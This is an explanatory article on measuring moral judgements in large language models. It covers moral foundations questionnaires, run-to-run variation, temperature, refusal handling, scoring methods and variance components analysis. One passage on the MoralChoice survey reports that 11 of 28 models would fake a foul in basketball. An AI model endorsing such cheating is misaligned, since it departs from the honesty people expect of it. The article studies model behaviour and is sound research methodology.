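# Measuring moral judgements in large language models: differences between models, variation within a model, and whether moral profiles are stable

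## Moral profiles of language models and what it means for one to be stable

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text one small piece at a time, using patterns it learned from an enormous body of writing. Developers then train it further to answer questions and follow instructions. Researchers have recently begun giving these models moral questionnaires that psychologists wrote for people. The researchers average the answers for each kind of moral concern, such as harm or loyalty, and publish the averages as the model's moral profile. They usually want to compare models with each other or with people, for example to see whether one model rates disloyalty less harshly than another, or rates unfairness more harshly than the average American does.

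A model's moral profile is worth knowing if it describes the model, but part of any published profile comes from how the researchers happened to ask. The same model can answer the same question differently on two occasions, and a trivial change of wording sometimes reverses its verdict. Researchers disagree about whether the rest of the profile is large enough to count as a characteristic of the model.

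### Moral foundations theory

Most of these profiles rest on moral foundations theory, which the psychologists Haidt and Joseph presented in 2004 to describe how morality differs between cultures. According to *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Different Sets of Moral Foundations* (Graham, Haidt and Nosek, 2009), Haidt and Joseph surveyed virtues from many cultures and eras and kept the five concerns that were widespread and already had a plausible evolutionary explanation. Care is the concern to protect vulnerable people from harm, and fairness covers reciprocity, justice and rights. Loyalty means self-sacrifice for one's group and vigilance against traitors. Authority covers obedience and respect from subordinates, and leadership and protection by superiors. Sanctity (purity, in some versions) grows out of disgust and the fear of contamination, and plays a large part in religious rules.

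Graham and his colleagues call care and fairness the individualizing foundations because both protect individuals. They call loyalty, authority and sanctity the binding foundations because these tie people into groups, roles and duties. In four studies, American liberals relied mainly on care and fairness, while conservatives drew more evenly on all five. People therefore tend to read a model's profile politically, so that high scores on care and low scores on loyalty look liberal. Graham and his colleagues warn against equating the two groups of foundations with the political left and right, since socialist movements have put the welfare of the group above the rights of individuals, and libertarians on the right prize individual liberty.

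The list of foundations has changed over time. Some researchers add liberty, the resentment people feel towards those who dominate them. *Morality Beyond the WEIRD* (Atari, Haidt and colleagues, 2023) uses data from 25 populations to argue that fairness is two foundations: equality (equal treatment and equal shares) and proportionality (rewards that match effort or merit). A model's profile can therefore have five or six scores, and two profiles with six scores may cover different foundations.

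### The questions that researchers put to models

Graham, Haidt and Nosek's *Moral Foundations Questionnaire* (2008) has 30 scored items, six for each of the original five foundations. For half of them, respondents rate how relevant a consideration is when they decide whether something is right or wrong, from 0 (not at all relevant) to 5 (extremely relevant). One loyalty item is "Whether or not someone did something to betray his or her group". The other half are statements such as "I am proud of my country's history", which respondents rate from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Two further items catch people who are not paying attention. In one of them, respondents rate the moral relevance of whether someone was good at math. Each foundation's score is the sum of its six answers and ranges from 0 to 30. Politically moderate Americans average 20.2 on care, 20.5 on fairness, 16.0 on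 loyalty, 16.5 on authority and 12.6 on sanctity.

*Mapping the Moral Domain* (Graham, Nosek and colleagues, 2011) introduced the Questionnaire to psychologists as a way to measure the full range of moral concerns, and hundreds of studies have used it since. It has weaknesses even when people answer it. Atari and colleagues point out that items meant to measure the same foundation often fall short of the usual standard for internal consistency, especially in diverse samples, and that scores may not be comparable between countries. Answers to the relevance half also show people's theories about their own moral judgement, and those theories may be wrong, as Graham and colleagues acknowledged when they first used such ratings.

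The Moral Foundations Vignettes, from 2015, use concrete acts instead of abstract considerations. Each vignette describes in one sentence something the respondent "sees", chosen to violate a single foundation. The respondent rates how wrong it is, from "not at all wrong" to "extremely wrong". In one loyalty vignette, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year. The set also covers liberty and includes some acts that are merely odd, such as refusing to replace an old rotary phone.

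Adapting either instrument to a model involves decisions that don't arise with people. *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models* (Kirgis, 2025) sent each vignette as a separate request and instructed the model to reply with the number first. *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (Nunes, Almeida and colleagues, 2024) put the whole Questionnaire and 68 vignettes into one conversation in shuffled order, so each rating could depend on earlier ones. It also told the model that it was an artificial intelligence that reacts to psychological scales. Both procedures are reasonable, but they may not give the same scores.

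Two other formats are common. In a forced-choice dilemma, the model must pick one of two outcomes, such as which of two groups an accident will kill. There is no scale, so researchers count how often the model picks each side. Takemoto (2024) used this format with GPT models, which appeared to favour saving more lives and saving humans over animals. In the other format, researchers give the model an account of an everyday conflict, such as a quarrel between flatmates about money, and ask it who was in the wrong. Many of these accounts come from internet forums where strangers have already voted on the answer. Neither format produces a profile by itself, because someone first has to decide which foundation is at stake in each case, and real quarrels usually involve several.

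### Why one model gives different answers

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a probability for every token it could produce next, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. Suppose a model has to rate the joking employee from 0 to 4, and the probabilities are 0.6 for "3", 0.3 for "2" and 0.1 for "4". Over a hundred requests it will answer "2" about thirty times, although nothing about the question or the model has changed. A setting called temperature controls the spread. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ at temperature 1, its probability at temperature $T$ is

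$$p_i(T) = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.5, the three probabilities become roughly 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02, which makes the model's answers look more consistent. At a temperature of 2, they become 0.47, 0.33 and 0.19. As the temperature approaches 0, the chance of choosing the most probable token approaches 1. Researchers use different settings. Kirgis left each model at its provider's default, while Nunes and colleagues ran GPT-4 at 1.2 and Claude 2.1 at 0.85 after informal trials.

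Suppose two models each rate the same ten loyalty vignettes once, and model A averages 2.9 while model B averages 2.6. (The numbers are invented.) This gap is not enough to conclude that A puts more weight on loyalty. Over ten vignettes, a gap of 0.3 is three points in total, which could be three acts that A rated "very wrong" and B rated "somewhat wrong". Even if the two models were identical, with the probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 on every vignette, random draws alone would produce a gap of 0.3 or more in either direction in about a third of such comparisons.

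Luck is only one possible explanation for the gap between A and B. B may be lenient about office gossip but severe about treason, in which case ten other vignettes might have reversed the order. The instruction before the vignettes may have affected the two models differently, or the models may have run at different temperatures. A condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the vignettes, the instruction or the temperature, is called a facet. The gap may also be genuine, meaning that A would still give harsher ratings on loyalty than B with other vignettes, other phrasings and newly sampled responses.

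Inter-model variation is the difference between the scores of different models. Intra-model variation is the difference among one model's scores when the run, wording, format or context changes. A run is a single answer sampled without changing any settings. The 0.3 difference in the example is inter-model variation by definition, but one run per vignette isn't enough to tell how much of it is due to intra-model variation.

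### Five questions in the word "stable"

Psychologists judge a measurement by its reliability, which is how far it gives the same result when repeated under equivalent conditions, and its validity, which is how far it measures what its users claim it measures. In *From Prompts to Constructs*, a review of psychological research on language models, Lin (2027) explains that poor reliability limits validity because a score's correlation with anything else cannot exceed the square root of the score's reliability. If a loyalty score had a reliability of 0.40, its correlation with disloyal behaviour could not exceed $\sqrt{0.40} \approx 0.63$, even if researchers measured the behaviour without error.

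High reliability, however, does not guarantee that scores reflect a model's moral views. Some models tend to agree with any statement they are given, and Lin cites models that endorsed both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert". In the agreement half of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, agreeing raises the score on every item, so a model that tends to agree would score high on all five foundations each time it was tested.

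So "the profile is stable" can be an answer to at least five different questions:

1. Does the profile repeat when the same model gets the same items again, with nothing changed?
2. Does it survive a change to equivalent wording?
3. Does it persist across assigned roles, across languages, and over time?
4. Do different instruments give the model the same profile?
5. Does the profile predict what the model does when nobody is giving it a questionnaire?

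It is easy to mistake one kind of stability for another. At temperature 0, a model's profile will be almost identical each time the same prompts are run, because the model always picks the most probable token, even when the runner-up is only slightly less probable. In such close cases, a new label or a comma may be enough to change the answer. Lin reports that when Oh and Demberg (2025) changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" in dilemmas like those Takemoto had used, many of the models' preferences reversed.

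A model whose answers are robust to rewording can still change them when given a role. The clearest case comes from personality research. Huang and colleagues (2024), again as Lin reports, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo a standard personality inventory every two weeks for about four months. Scores held steady across two versions of the model and varied less across thousands of prompt variations than human scores do from person to person, but they shifted when the prompt assigned the model a personality. Whether this should count against stability is debatable. A model that plays a cruel character on request is following an instruction, and an actor's performance doesn't show that the actor has no character. A profile that changed with the language of the question or after an unannounced update would be more worrying, because nobody had asked for different morals.

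A profile could pass all of these tests and still hold only for the instrument used to measure it. Nunes and colleagues found that GPT-4 and Claude 2.1, both since superseded, were reasonably consistent by human standards within the Questionnaire and within the Vignettes, but their scores on one hardly predicted their scores on the other. Even agreement between the two would not have shown how the models behave in a different kind of task, such as drafting a reference for a disloyal employee. Both instruments use ratings on a numbered scale, and both were probably in the training data, so a shared habit of answering could produce agreement between them.

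Researchers can reduce some instability by averaging over more runs, because random differences between runs tend to cancel out. So a profile that looks erratic in a single run may be steady as an average over fifty. Averaging doesn't remove an effect of wording, because all fifty runs share the same wording.

### Trait of the model or product of the asking

Researchers who regard a profile as a characteristic of the model argue from how models are trained. The training text is skewed in particular directions, and developers then reward some answers over others, each in their own way. These influences affect a model's answers to all sorts of prompts, so they should leave a pattern that becomes visible once the noise averages out. The best-known sign of such a pattern is that models from the same developer tend to resemble one another. Kirgis found this in a comparison of 21 models, but says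 only that it is consistent with an effect of training, not that it demonstrates one. On this view, sensitivity to wording is part of the noise and doesn't rule out a profile, just as few people conclude that humans have no values because their survey answers shift with wording.

Lin doubts that the comparison with people holds. Human personality traits stay very consistent over months and years, whereas a model can answer consistently under one fixed procedure and then change its answers because of a bracket in the prompt. Repeated questioning may be "prompt archaeology" rather than measurement, finding whichever features of the prompt happen to trigger a consistent pattern. If so, a loyalty score describes the model and the prompt together, and the model may have no score independent of how it is questioned.

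The evidence does not fully support either position. Models from the same developer could resemble each other because they share a style of answering, such as rarely using the top of the scale, rather than because of anything to do with loyalty. Reversed preferences prove that wording can change a verdict, but a few striking cases do not show how often this happens, and many of those in Lin's review involve GPT-3.5 or GPT-4.

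The two sides also make different predictions. Suppose a sterner instruction adds half a point to every model's loyalty ratings, moving model A from 2.9 to 3.4 and model B from 2.6 to 3.1. Model A is still harder on disloyalty than model B, by the same 0.3 points. If the instruction instead raises A's ratings and lowers B's, the difference between the models depends on the instruction. To find out which of these happens, researchers have to vary models, items, wordings and runs in one design and use variance components analysis to estimate how much each contributes to the variation in scores.

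## Scoring a model's answers and measuring variation between identical runs

Researchers have to convert each answer into a number before they can work out how much of a profile comes from the model and how much comes from how the questions are asked. Two careful researchers can convert the answers differently and get different profiles from the same model.

### From one vignette to a foundation score

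In one of the care vignettes that Kirgis used, a girl laughs at another student who has forgotten her lines in a school play. The model puts a rating from 0 to 4 on the first line of its reply, and the researcher's software reads and stores that rating.

Models don't always answer in the requested format. One may write "3: Very wrong" or "I'd call that very wrong", and a rule that accepts only a bare digit would discard both answers. *Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) looked first for an exact match, then for common variants of the expected answer, and then for matches after reducing words to their stems. Strict rules can remove whole models from a study. *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, 2026) tested 37 models as graders of other models' output, and seven failed an initial test of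 returning answers in a simple machine-readable format. Gemini 1.5 Pro also had trouble with the format, partly because it left out closing brackets, and it stayed in the study only because the researchers made their software less strict.

Free text is harder to score. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had a second model sort unstructured advice into five verdicts about who was at fault. Two people who checked a sample of 100 replies agreed with each other on only 66.1 per cent, so some of the apparent variation in such data comes from the sorting.

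The researcher then averages the runs for each vignette, and averages those results across the vignettes for each foundation. Pooling all the answers would give less weight to any vignette that the model often refused to rate. Kirgis also subtracts the average human rating of each vignette, because the acts in one foundation's set may be worse than those in another's.

### Refusals and other missing answers

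Some replies contain no rating. The model may decline to judge or return an empty string, and sometimes the provider's filter blocks the question before the model sees it. Biskupski and Kleber had to drop OpenAI's o1, o1-mini and o3-mini for this reason. Most researchers exclude missing answers. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) excluded 37 of 3,000 calls (1.2 per cent) because they failed or came back malformed, which can hardly have affected the results.

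Leaving refusals out is harmless only if they are unrelated to the ratings the model would have given. In a moral questionnaire, they probably are related. Graphic vignettes seem the most likely to trigger a refusal, and one in the sanctity set describes a man who has sex with a frozen chicken before cooking it. A model might rate seven mild sanctity vignettes 2 and refuse three graphic ones that it would have rated 4. Its average would be 2.0 over the seven it answered, but 2.6 over all ten, so it looks more lenient about sanctity because its harshest ratings are missing. Statisticians call such data "missing not at random".

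More runs won't supply the missing ratings if the model refuses the same three vignettes every time. A researcher can still calculate how much those ratings could change the average, which would be 1.4 if they were all 0 and 2.6 if they were all 4. Comparing two models only on vignettes that both answered is fairer than comparing their raw averages, although the result covers only the milder acts. A published profile should give the refusal rate for each foundation.

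Averages over several models have the same weakness. *Do Large Language Models Encode Institutional Experience?* (2026) compares moral ratings across nine languages, and where some models refused, it averages over the models that answered. If a strict model refused to answer in one language, the average for that language would look more permissive, even if no model's judgements had changed.

Scherrer and colleagues tried to prevent refusals by forbidding replies that begin with phrases such as "I cannot". This mostly worked, though several models still refused some of the harder dilemmas. When a model gave no valid answer to one form of a question, the researchers assigned each of the two options a probability of 0.5. This keeps every dilemma in the data, but it gives a model that always refuses the same score as one that chooses each option half the time. Forbidding refusals also changes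 the question to which option the model would pick if it had to pick one.

### Averaging samples or reading the probabilities

There are two common ways to get a vignette's score. A researcher can ask the question many times and average the ratings, or ask once and read off the probability that the model gave to each rating. Suppose the three most probable tokens are 3, with probability 0.60, 2 with 0.25 and 4 with 0.10. Multiplying each rating by its probability and adding up gives

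$$0.60 \times 3 + 0.25 \times 2 + 0.10 \times 4 = 2.70$$

The three probabilities cover only 0.95 of the total, so this sum treats the other 0.05 as a rating of 0. Dividing the sum by 0.95 gives 2.84.

The better figure depends on which tokens hold the missing 0.05 of probability. If it belongs to the rating 0, the average is 2.70, and if it belongs to the rating 1, the average is 2.75. If it belongs to words that would begin a refusal, 2.84 is the average of the ratings the model would give. Any error in the unadjusted sum makes it too low, and the error is larger for a model that spreads its probability over many tokens. Kirgis published the unadjusted version and could apply it to only some of the models in the comparison.

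Reading probabilities is more precise, because one call gives what would otherwise take many samples to estimate. But some providers don't reveal them, so Scherrer and colleagues had to sample answers from GPT-4 and Claude 1.3. The two methods also agree only if the sampling temperature is 1. At temperature 0 the model in the example would answer 3 every time, and its score would be 3 instead of 2.84.

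Reasoning models write out a long deliberation before they answer, and this may largely determine the rating they give. The rating 3 might have a probability of 0.99 after one line of reasoning and 0.05 after another. The probabilities from a single call depend on the reasoning produced in that call, and can be far from the average over all the reasoning the model might have produced. To estimate that average, the researcher has to sample the whole reply repeatedly.

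Even where probabilities are available they are not perfectly fixed. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) reports that they can shift slightly between identical requests.

### Three measures of disagreement between runs

For ratings on a scale, the usual measure of run-to-run variation is the standard deviation. If a model gives the ratings $x_1, \dots, x_n$ over $n$ identical runs, with average $\bar{x}$, it is

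$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{r=1}^{n}(x_r - \bar{x})^2}$$

After the researcher divides the example model's three probabilities by 0.95, the standard deviation of its answers is about 0.59. A typical answer is a little over half a point from the average.

Verdicts such as "the narrator is at fault" have no numerical distance between them, so researchers often measure exact agreement, the share of items on which every run gives the same verdict. This measure is easy to understand but depends heavily on the number of runs. If a model gives one verdict with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, three runs all agree 73 per cent of the time, but ten runs all agree only 35 per cent of the time. Exact agreement can therefore be compared between two studies only if both used the same number of runs.

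It also looks impressive whenever one verdict is very common. Biskupski and Kleber therefore report Fleiss' kappa as well, which subtracts the agreement that chance alone would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{P - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P$ is the observed agreement between pairs of runs and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose a model returns one verdict for 90 per cent of items and another for the rest. Two runs that assigned verdicts at random in these proportions would agree on 82 per cent of items, so an observed agreement of 90 per cent gives a kappa of only 0.44.

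Entropy uses the whole spread of answers. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva ran each scenario 15 times and calculated

$$\text{NE} = \frac{q_1 \log(1/q_1) + \dots + q_m \log(1/q_m)}{\log m}$$

for $m$ possible verdicts, with $q_1$ as the share of runs that gave the first verdict, and so on. Dividing by $\log m$ puts this normalized entropy between 0, when all runs agree, and 1, when the runs divide equally among all the verdicts. With five verdicts and a split of 12 runs to 3, the shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The sum comes to 0.50 in natural logarithms, $\log 5$ is 1.61, and the normalized entropy is 0.31. An even split between two verdicts would give only 0.43, because three of the five would still be unused.

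Entropy is a poor measure of variation on rating scales because it ignores how far apart the ratings are. A model that answers 2 in twelve runs and 3 in three runs has the same entropy as one that answers 0 in twelve runs and 4 in three, but the second model's standard deviation is four times as large.

### Why temperature zero is not a solution

Even at temperature 0, the same prompt sometimes produces different answers. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so the order in which they add numbers can change the last digits of the total. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) illustrates this by adding 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 in different orders.

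A computer that adds numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors every time, so rounding alone can't explain the variation. But providers process many users' requests in batches, and the size of the batch can change the order of the additions. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) credits this account to He and colleagues at the company Thinking Machines Lab. The probabilities a model computes can therefore change slightly with how busy the server is. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, it can change which one ranks first, and everything the model writes afterwards follows from that token. A reasoning model writes thousands of tokens before its verdict, so there are many points at which this can happen.

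According to *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026), engineers can remove the problem if they accept slower processing. Researchers who run a model on their own machines can use this fix, but those who send questions to a commercial service can't control how it processes them.

Even if every run at temperature 0 gave identical answers, the scores could exaggerate the difference between two models. Suppose model A rates each of ten loyalty vignettes 3 with probability 0.55 and 2 with probability 0.45, and model B has these probabilities reversed. Their true averages are 2.55 and 2.45. At temperature 0, each model always gives its more probable rating, so A scores 3.0 and B scores 2.0. The difference grows from 0.1 points to 1 point, and repeating the runs would not reveal this because the scores would not vary.

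### Updates and caches

Repeated runs are informative only if they come from the same model and the model actually answers each time. Providers sometimes change a model without announcing it. Lin (2026), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, calls these silent updates the greatest threat to reproducibility at temperature 0, ahead of rounding and changes to the provider's equipment. An update halfway through a study looks like noise between runs. If the update happens after the researcher has tested model A but before testing model B, it may look like a difference between the models. Lin advises researchers to request an exact dated version through the provider's API and to record the date of every query. Scherrer and colleagues logged the time of their queries to the millisecond, but they could not stop a provider from changing a model during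 the survey.

Caching answers can make a model look perfectly consistent, because fifty identical requests would return fifty copies of one run. Many providers cache the processed form of a prompt to save work, but this is harmless because the model still generates a new answer. Lin found no sign that OpenAI or Anthropic cached answers, but the software that researchers put between themselves and the provider may do so. Lin suggests disabling such a cache or adding a unique code to each prompt. Disabling it is safer, because a unique code makes every prompt slightly different, which can affect the answer.

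### How much recent models vary

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva had each model judge 2,939 posts three times. The posts were from early 2025, on a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in an everyday conflict. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict in all three runs on 96.1 per cent of the posts and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6 per cent, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Qwen2.5-72B in between. The noise floor, meaning the share of posts on which a model's identical runs disagreed, was therefore 4 to 13 per cent.

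The models rank in the same order by normalized entropy, calculated from 15 runs on each of 200 posts: 0.043 for GPT-4.1, 0.055 for Claude, 0.093 for Qwen and 0.157 for DeepSeek. If one run differs from the other 14, the value for that post is 0.15. GPT-4.1's average is low enough that it must have given the same answer in all 15 runs on at least seven posts in ten.

These figures come from runs at a temperature of 0.4, and the models would probably have varied more at 1. If one token determines the verdict, two verdicts with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 at temperature 1 have probabilities of about 0.97 and 0.03 at 0.4.

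Madur reports newer measurements from Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3.5-397B, each with its reasoning mode on and off. Three runs gave conflicting verdicts on between 0 and 7 of 100 scenarios, depending on the model and mode. Gemini, DeepSeek and Qwen still varied somewhat at temperature 0. Anthropic does not allow temperature 0 when Claude's reasoning is on, so researchers have to measure the variation in that mode.

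The newer models are not necessarily steadier than those tested on the Reddit posts. Much of their apparent consistency may come from Madur offering only two verdicts instead of five. In the same runs, each model also picked the ethical theory behind its verdict from six options, and that choice varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios. Many of the scenarios were also textbook cases, such as the trolley problem, that were almost certainly in the models' training data.

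Turning reasoning on changed the majority verdict on 1 per cent of scenarios for Claude and Gemini, 6 per cent for GPT-5.5, 8 per cent for DeepSeek and 9 per cent for Qwen. Each majority is based on three runs, so random variation between runs could account for some of these changes. Claude used an average of 33 reasoning tokens per call, compared with 2,639 for Qwen, and its verdicts may have rarely changed because it did so little reasoning.

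### What more runs can and cannot fix

The average of $n$ independent runs has a standard error, its typical distance from the average of infinitely many runs, of

$$\text{SE} = \frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With the standard deviation of 0.59 from the earlier example, the standard error is 0.19 for ten runs and 0.09 for forty, so quadrupling the number of runs halves it. Lin suggests anything from 5 to 100 runs, or continuing until the 95 per cent confidence interval is narrow enough, for example 0.2 either side of the average on a five-point scale. For this vignette, that would take about 33 runs.

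Items are another matter. Ten loyalty vignettes stand in for all the disloyal acts that someone could have written about, and some acts are worse than others. Suppose a model's average ratings of individual loyalty vignettes have a standard deviation of 0.8. As an estimate of how harshly the model judges disloyalty in general, its loyalty score then has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8^2}{10} + \frac{0.59^2}{10n}}$$

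This comes to 0.31 with one run per vignette, 0.26 with ten and 0.25 with a hundred. More runs cannot bring it below 0.25, but forty vignettes with one run each would lower it to 0.16. Extra runs also don't reduce the influence of the wording, because every run uses the same wording.

### MoralChoice

MoralChoice, an early and influential survey by Scherrer and colleagues, dealt with variation between runs and between wordings together. It contains 687 clear scenarios, such as whether a driver should stop for a pedestrian, and 680 ambiguous ones, such as whether to help a terminally ill mother end her life, each with two possible actions. The scenarios follow the philosopher Bernard Gert's ten moral rules ("Do not kill", "Do not cheat") instead of the moral foundations, so the survey doesn't produce the usual kind of moral profile. The researchers gave it to 28 models in May and June 2023,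 all long since superseded.

They asked each question in three formats, with the two actions in both orders, making six forms. The model had to answer A or B, repeat its preferred action word for word, or say yes or no to whether it preferred one action to the other. They sampled each form at temperature 1, five times for clear scenarios and ten times for ambiguous ones, which gave 30 answers per clear scenario and 60 per ambiguous one.

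The action likelihood is the probability that the model chooses an action under one form of the question. In principle it is the total probability of every reply that amounts to choosing that action, and in practice the researchers estimated it from the share of samples that did. Averaging over the six forms gives the marginal action likelihood. If it is 0.5, however, the model may be undecided, or it may be following some irrelevant feature of the question. To tell these apart, Scherrer and colleagues measured the average entropy within each form, which is the model's uncertainty, and how far the forms differ from one another, which is its inconsistency. When all forms count equally, the two add up exactly to the entropy of the marginal likelihood. Three invented models show how this works, with entropy in bits:

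| Behaviour of the model | Marginal likelihood of action 1 | Uncertainty within forms | Inconsistency between forms | Total entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always picks the action listed first | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Picks at random | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Picks action 1 in 80 per cent of runs, in every form | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0 | 0.72 |

In the clear cases, most models chose the action that human annotators preferred. Some of the smallest models did not do so reliably, and the two measures show that they failed in different ways. OpenAI's text-ada-001, text-babbage-001 and text-curie-001 were certain within each question form but changed their answers between forms. Small models from Google and the BigScience project were consistent between forms but uncertain. Some models also failed unexpectedly in scenarios about cheating in games. *Evaluating LLM Responses to Moral Scenarios* (Shi and Scherrer,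 2024), a plain-language account of the survey, reports that 11 of the 28 models would fake a foul in basketball.

Most models were uncertain in the ambiguous cases, as one would hope, but seven, including GPT-4 and Claude 1.3, had clear preferences, with an average split of about 80 to 20. GPT-4, Claude 1.3, Claude Instant 1.1 and Google's text-bison-001 also largely agreed with one another. The correlations between their marginal likelihoods were all at least 0.75, while none of the four correlated above 0.28 with any member of a mostly open-source group. Scherrer and colleagues suspect that training on human preferences produced this consensus, but they could not test this.

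Researchers still use the MoralChoice survey. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) creates new variations of its ambiguous cases and keeps the marginal action likelihood as its measure of preference. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) uses the survey to check whether verdicts stay the same when the two options are reversed, and uses other tests to judge the quality of the verdicts.

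The marginal likelihood depends on which question forms are used to calculate it. Scherrer and colleagues gave their six forms equal weight because nobody knows how often real users phrase a question in each way. They acknowledge that a different choice could change the conclusions about what a model prefers.

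## Separating differences between models from noise with variance components

Suppose a researcher gives several models the same vignettes, phrases the instructions in several ways, and sends every combination more than once. Variance components analysis divides the total variance of the ratings among the models' profiles, the vignettes, the wordings and chance.

### A rating as a sum of effects

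The analysis treats each rating $Y$ as a sum of separate effects:

$$Y = \mu + M + F + I + P + MF + MI + MP + FP + IP + MFP + MIP + \text{run}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of all the ratings, and every other term is a departure from what the simpler terms predict. Each item belongs to one foundation, so the item effect compares an act only with other acts from the same foundation.

| Term | Meaning |
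|---|---|
| M (model) | How severe this model is overall |
| F (foundation) | How harshly models in general rate this foundation's items |
| I (item) | How bad this act is compared with the foundation's other acts |
| P (wording) | How far this wording raises or lowers everyone's ratings |
| MF | How much harsher or milder this model is on this foundation than M and F predict |
| MI | This model's particular reaction to this act |
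| MP | This model's particular reaction to this wording, on all foundations alike |
| FP | This wording's effect on one foundation, in all models alike |
| IP | This wording's effect on one act, in all models alike |
| MFP | This wording's effect on one foundation in this model only |
| MIP | This wording's effect on one act in this model only |
| run | Random differences between identical requests |

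An instruction that makes every model's ratings harsher by the same amount has only a wording effect, while one that shifts some models' ratings more than others also has an MP effect. A model that rates office gossip leniently but treason harshly has MI effects in opposite directions on those two items.

The researcher estimates a variance for each term, written V(M), V(MF) and so on. A variance of 0.04 means that effects of that kind are typically about 0.2 points, the square root of 0.04.

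### Severity and profile

A high loyalty score looks like concern for loyalty, but a severe model scores high on everything. Take three invented models and, for simplicity, two foundations:

| Model | Care score | Loyalty score | Severity (M) | Profile (MF) on care | Profile (MF) on loyalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.3 | 2.9 | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| B | 3.0 | 2.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | +0.1 |
| C | 3.3 | 2.3 | −0.1 | +0.2 | −0.2 |

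Model A is 0.3 points harsher than model B on both loyalty and care, so the two have the same profile and differ only in severity. B and C are equally severe overall, but C puts more weight on care and less on loyalty. C's profile score on care is 0.2, which is its care score of 3.3 minus its own average of 2.8, minus another 0.3 because the three models on average rate care 0.3 above their own averages.

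A profile in this sense depends on which other models are in the study. If the researcher had tested only model C, its one-point gap between care and loyalty could have meant either that C rates disloyalty leniently or that the care vignettes describe worse acts.

Differences in severity between models can be as large as the differences a researcher wants to measure. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) had seven models from seven developers score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures, such as sentiment and climate risk. They picked the models in November 2025, choosing cheap ones because researchers tend to use those for large jobs. On average, 33 per cent of the variance came from some models consistently scoring higher than others, and 34 per cent from differences between calls on which the models agreed. The remaining 32 per cent came from individual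 models scoring particular calls unusually high or low, along with any chance variation. Nobody knows whether moral ratings divide in similar proportions, but a table of raw foundation scores could easily reflect the models' severity more than their moral profiles.

### The generalisability coefficient

Generalisability theory, which the psychologist Lee Cronbach and three colleagues set out in 1972, is a method for working out how far a score would hold up under other conditions of measurement. Its main summary is the generalisability coefficient. For a moral profile, with $i$ items per foundation, $p$ wordings and $r$ runs, it is

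$$G = \frac{V(MF)}{V(MF) + \dfrac{V(MI)}{i} + \dfrac{V(MFP)}{p} + \dfrac{V(MIP)}{ip} + \dfrac{V(\text{run})}{ipr}}$$

The numerator is the variance of the true profiles, and the denominator is the variance of the profiles observed in a study with this design. G is also roughly the expected correlation between the profiles from the original study and those from a full repeat on the same models with new items, wordings and runs.

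Seven of the effects are missing from the formula. F, I, P, FP and IP are the same for every model, so they cancel when the researcher compares models, provided that every model received the same items and wordings. M and MP are the same for every foundation, so they disappear when the researcher subtracts each model's own average. (That subtraction also shrinks all the remaining variances by the same factor, which leaves G unchanged.)

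The average of $n$ independent values, each with variance $V$, has variance $V/n$. A foundation score averages $i \times p \times r$ ratings, so the divisor for each effect's variance is the number of independent values of that effect in those ratings.

- A model has one reaction to each act. The score therefore contains $i$ values of MI, however often the researcher repeats or rephrases the item, and the divisor is $i$.
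- A wording shifts the model's ratings on a whole foundation at once. All the items share that shift, so there are only $p$ values of MFP, and adding items does nothing to average them out.
- MIP takes a new value for each pairing of an item with a wording, which makes $ip$ values.
- Chance produces a new value on every call, so its variance is divided by all $ipr$ of them.

The true profile effect MF is identical in every rating of a foundation, which is why it has no divisor.

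### Items, wordings or runs

An invented example shows how much the divisors matter. Suppose V(MF) = 0.04, V(MI) = 0.20, V(MFP) = 0.06, V(MIP) = 0.10 and V(run) = 0.20, and the researcher has 16 items per foundation, one wording and ten runs. The error is

$$\frac{0.20}{16} + \frac{0.06}{1} + \frac{0.10}{16} + \frac{0.20}{160} = 0.0125 + 0.06 + 0.00625 + 0.00125 = 0.08$$

and G is 0.04/0.12, or 0.33. Two thirds of the variance in the observed profiles is error. Most of that error comes from MFP, which makes up only a tenth of the variance in a single rating (0.06 of 0.60) but three quarters of the error in the averaged score, because nothing in this design averages it out.

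The same components give these results for other designs:

| Items per foundation | Wordings | Runs | Calls per foundation | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 16 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 1 | 10 | 160 | 0.33 |
| 16 | 1 | 100 | 1,600 | 0.34 |
| 160 | 1 | 1 | 160 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 10 | 1 | 160 | 0.66 |
| 23 | 7 | 1 | 161 | 0.68 |
| 32 | 20 | 1 | 640 | 0.80 |

Going from 10 runs to 100 requires 1,440 extra calls per foundation and raises G by less than 0.01. Using the original 160 calls for ten wordings with one run each doubles G. With only 16 items, G can't exceed 0.76 however many wordings are used, because the error from MI stays at 0.0125.

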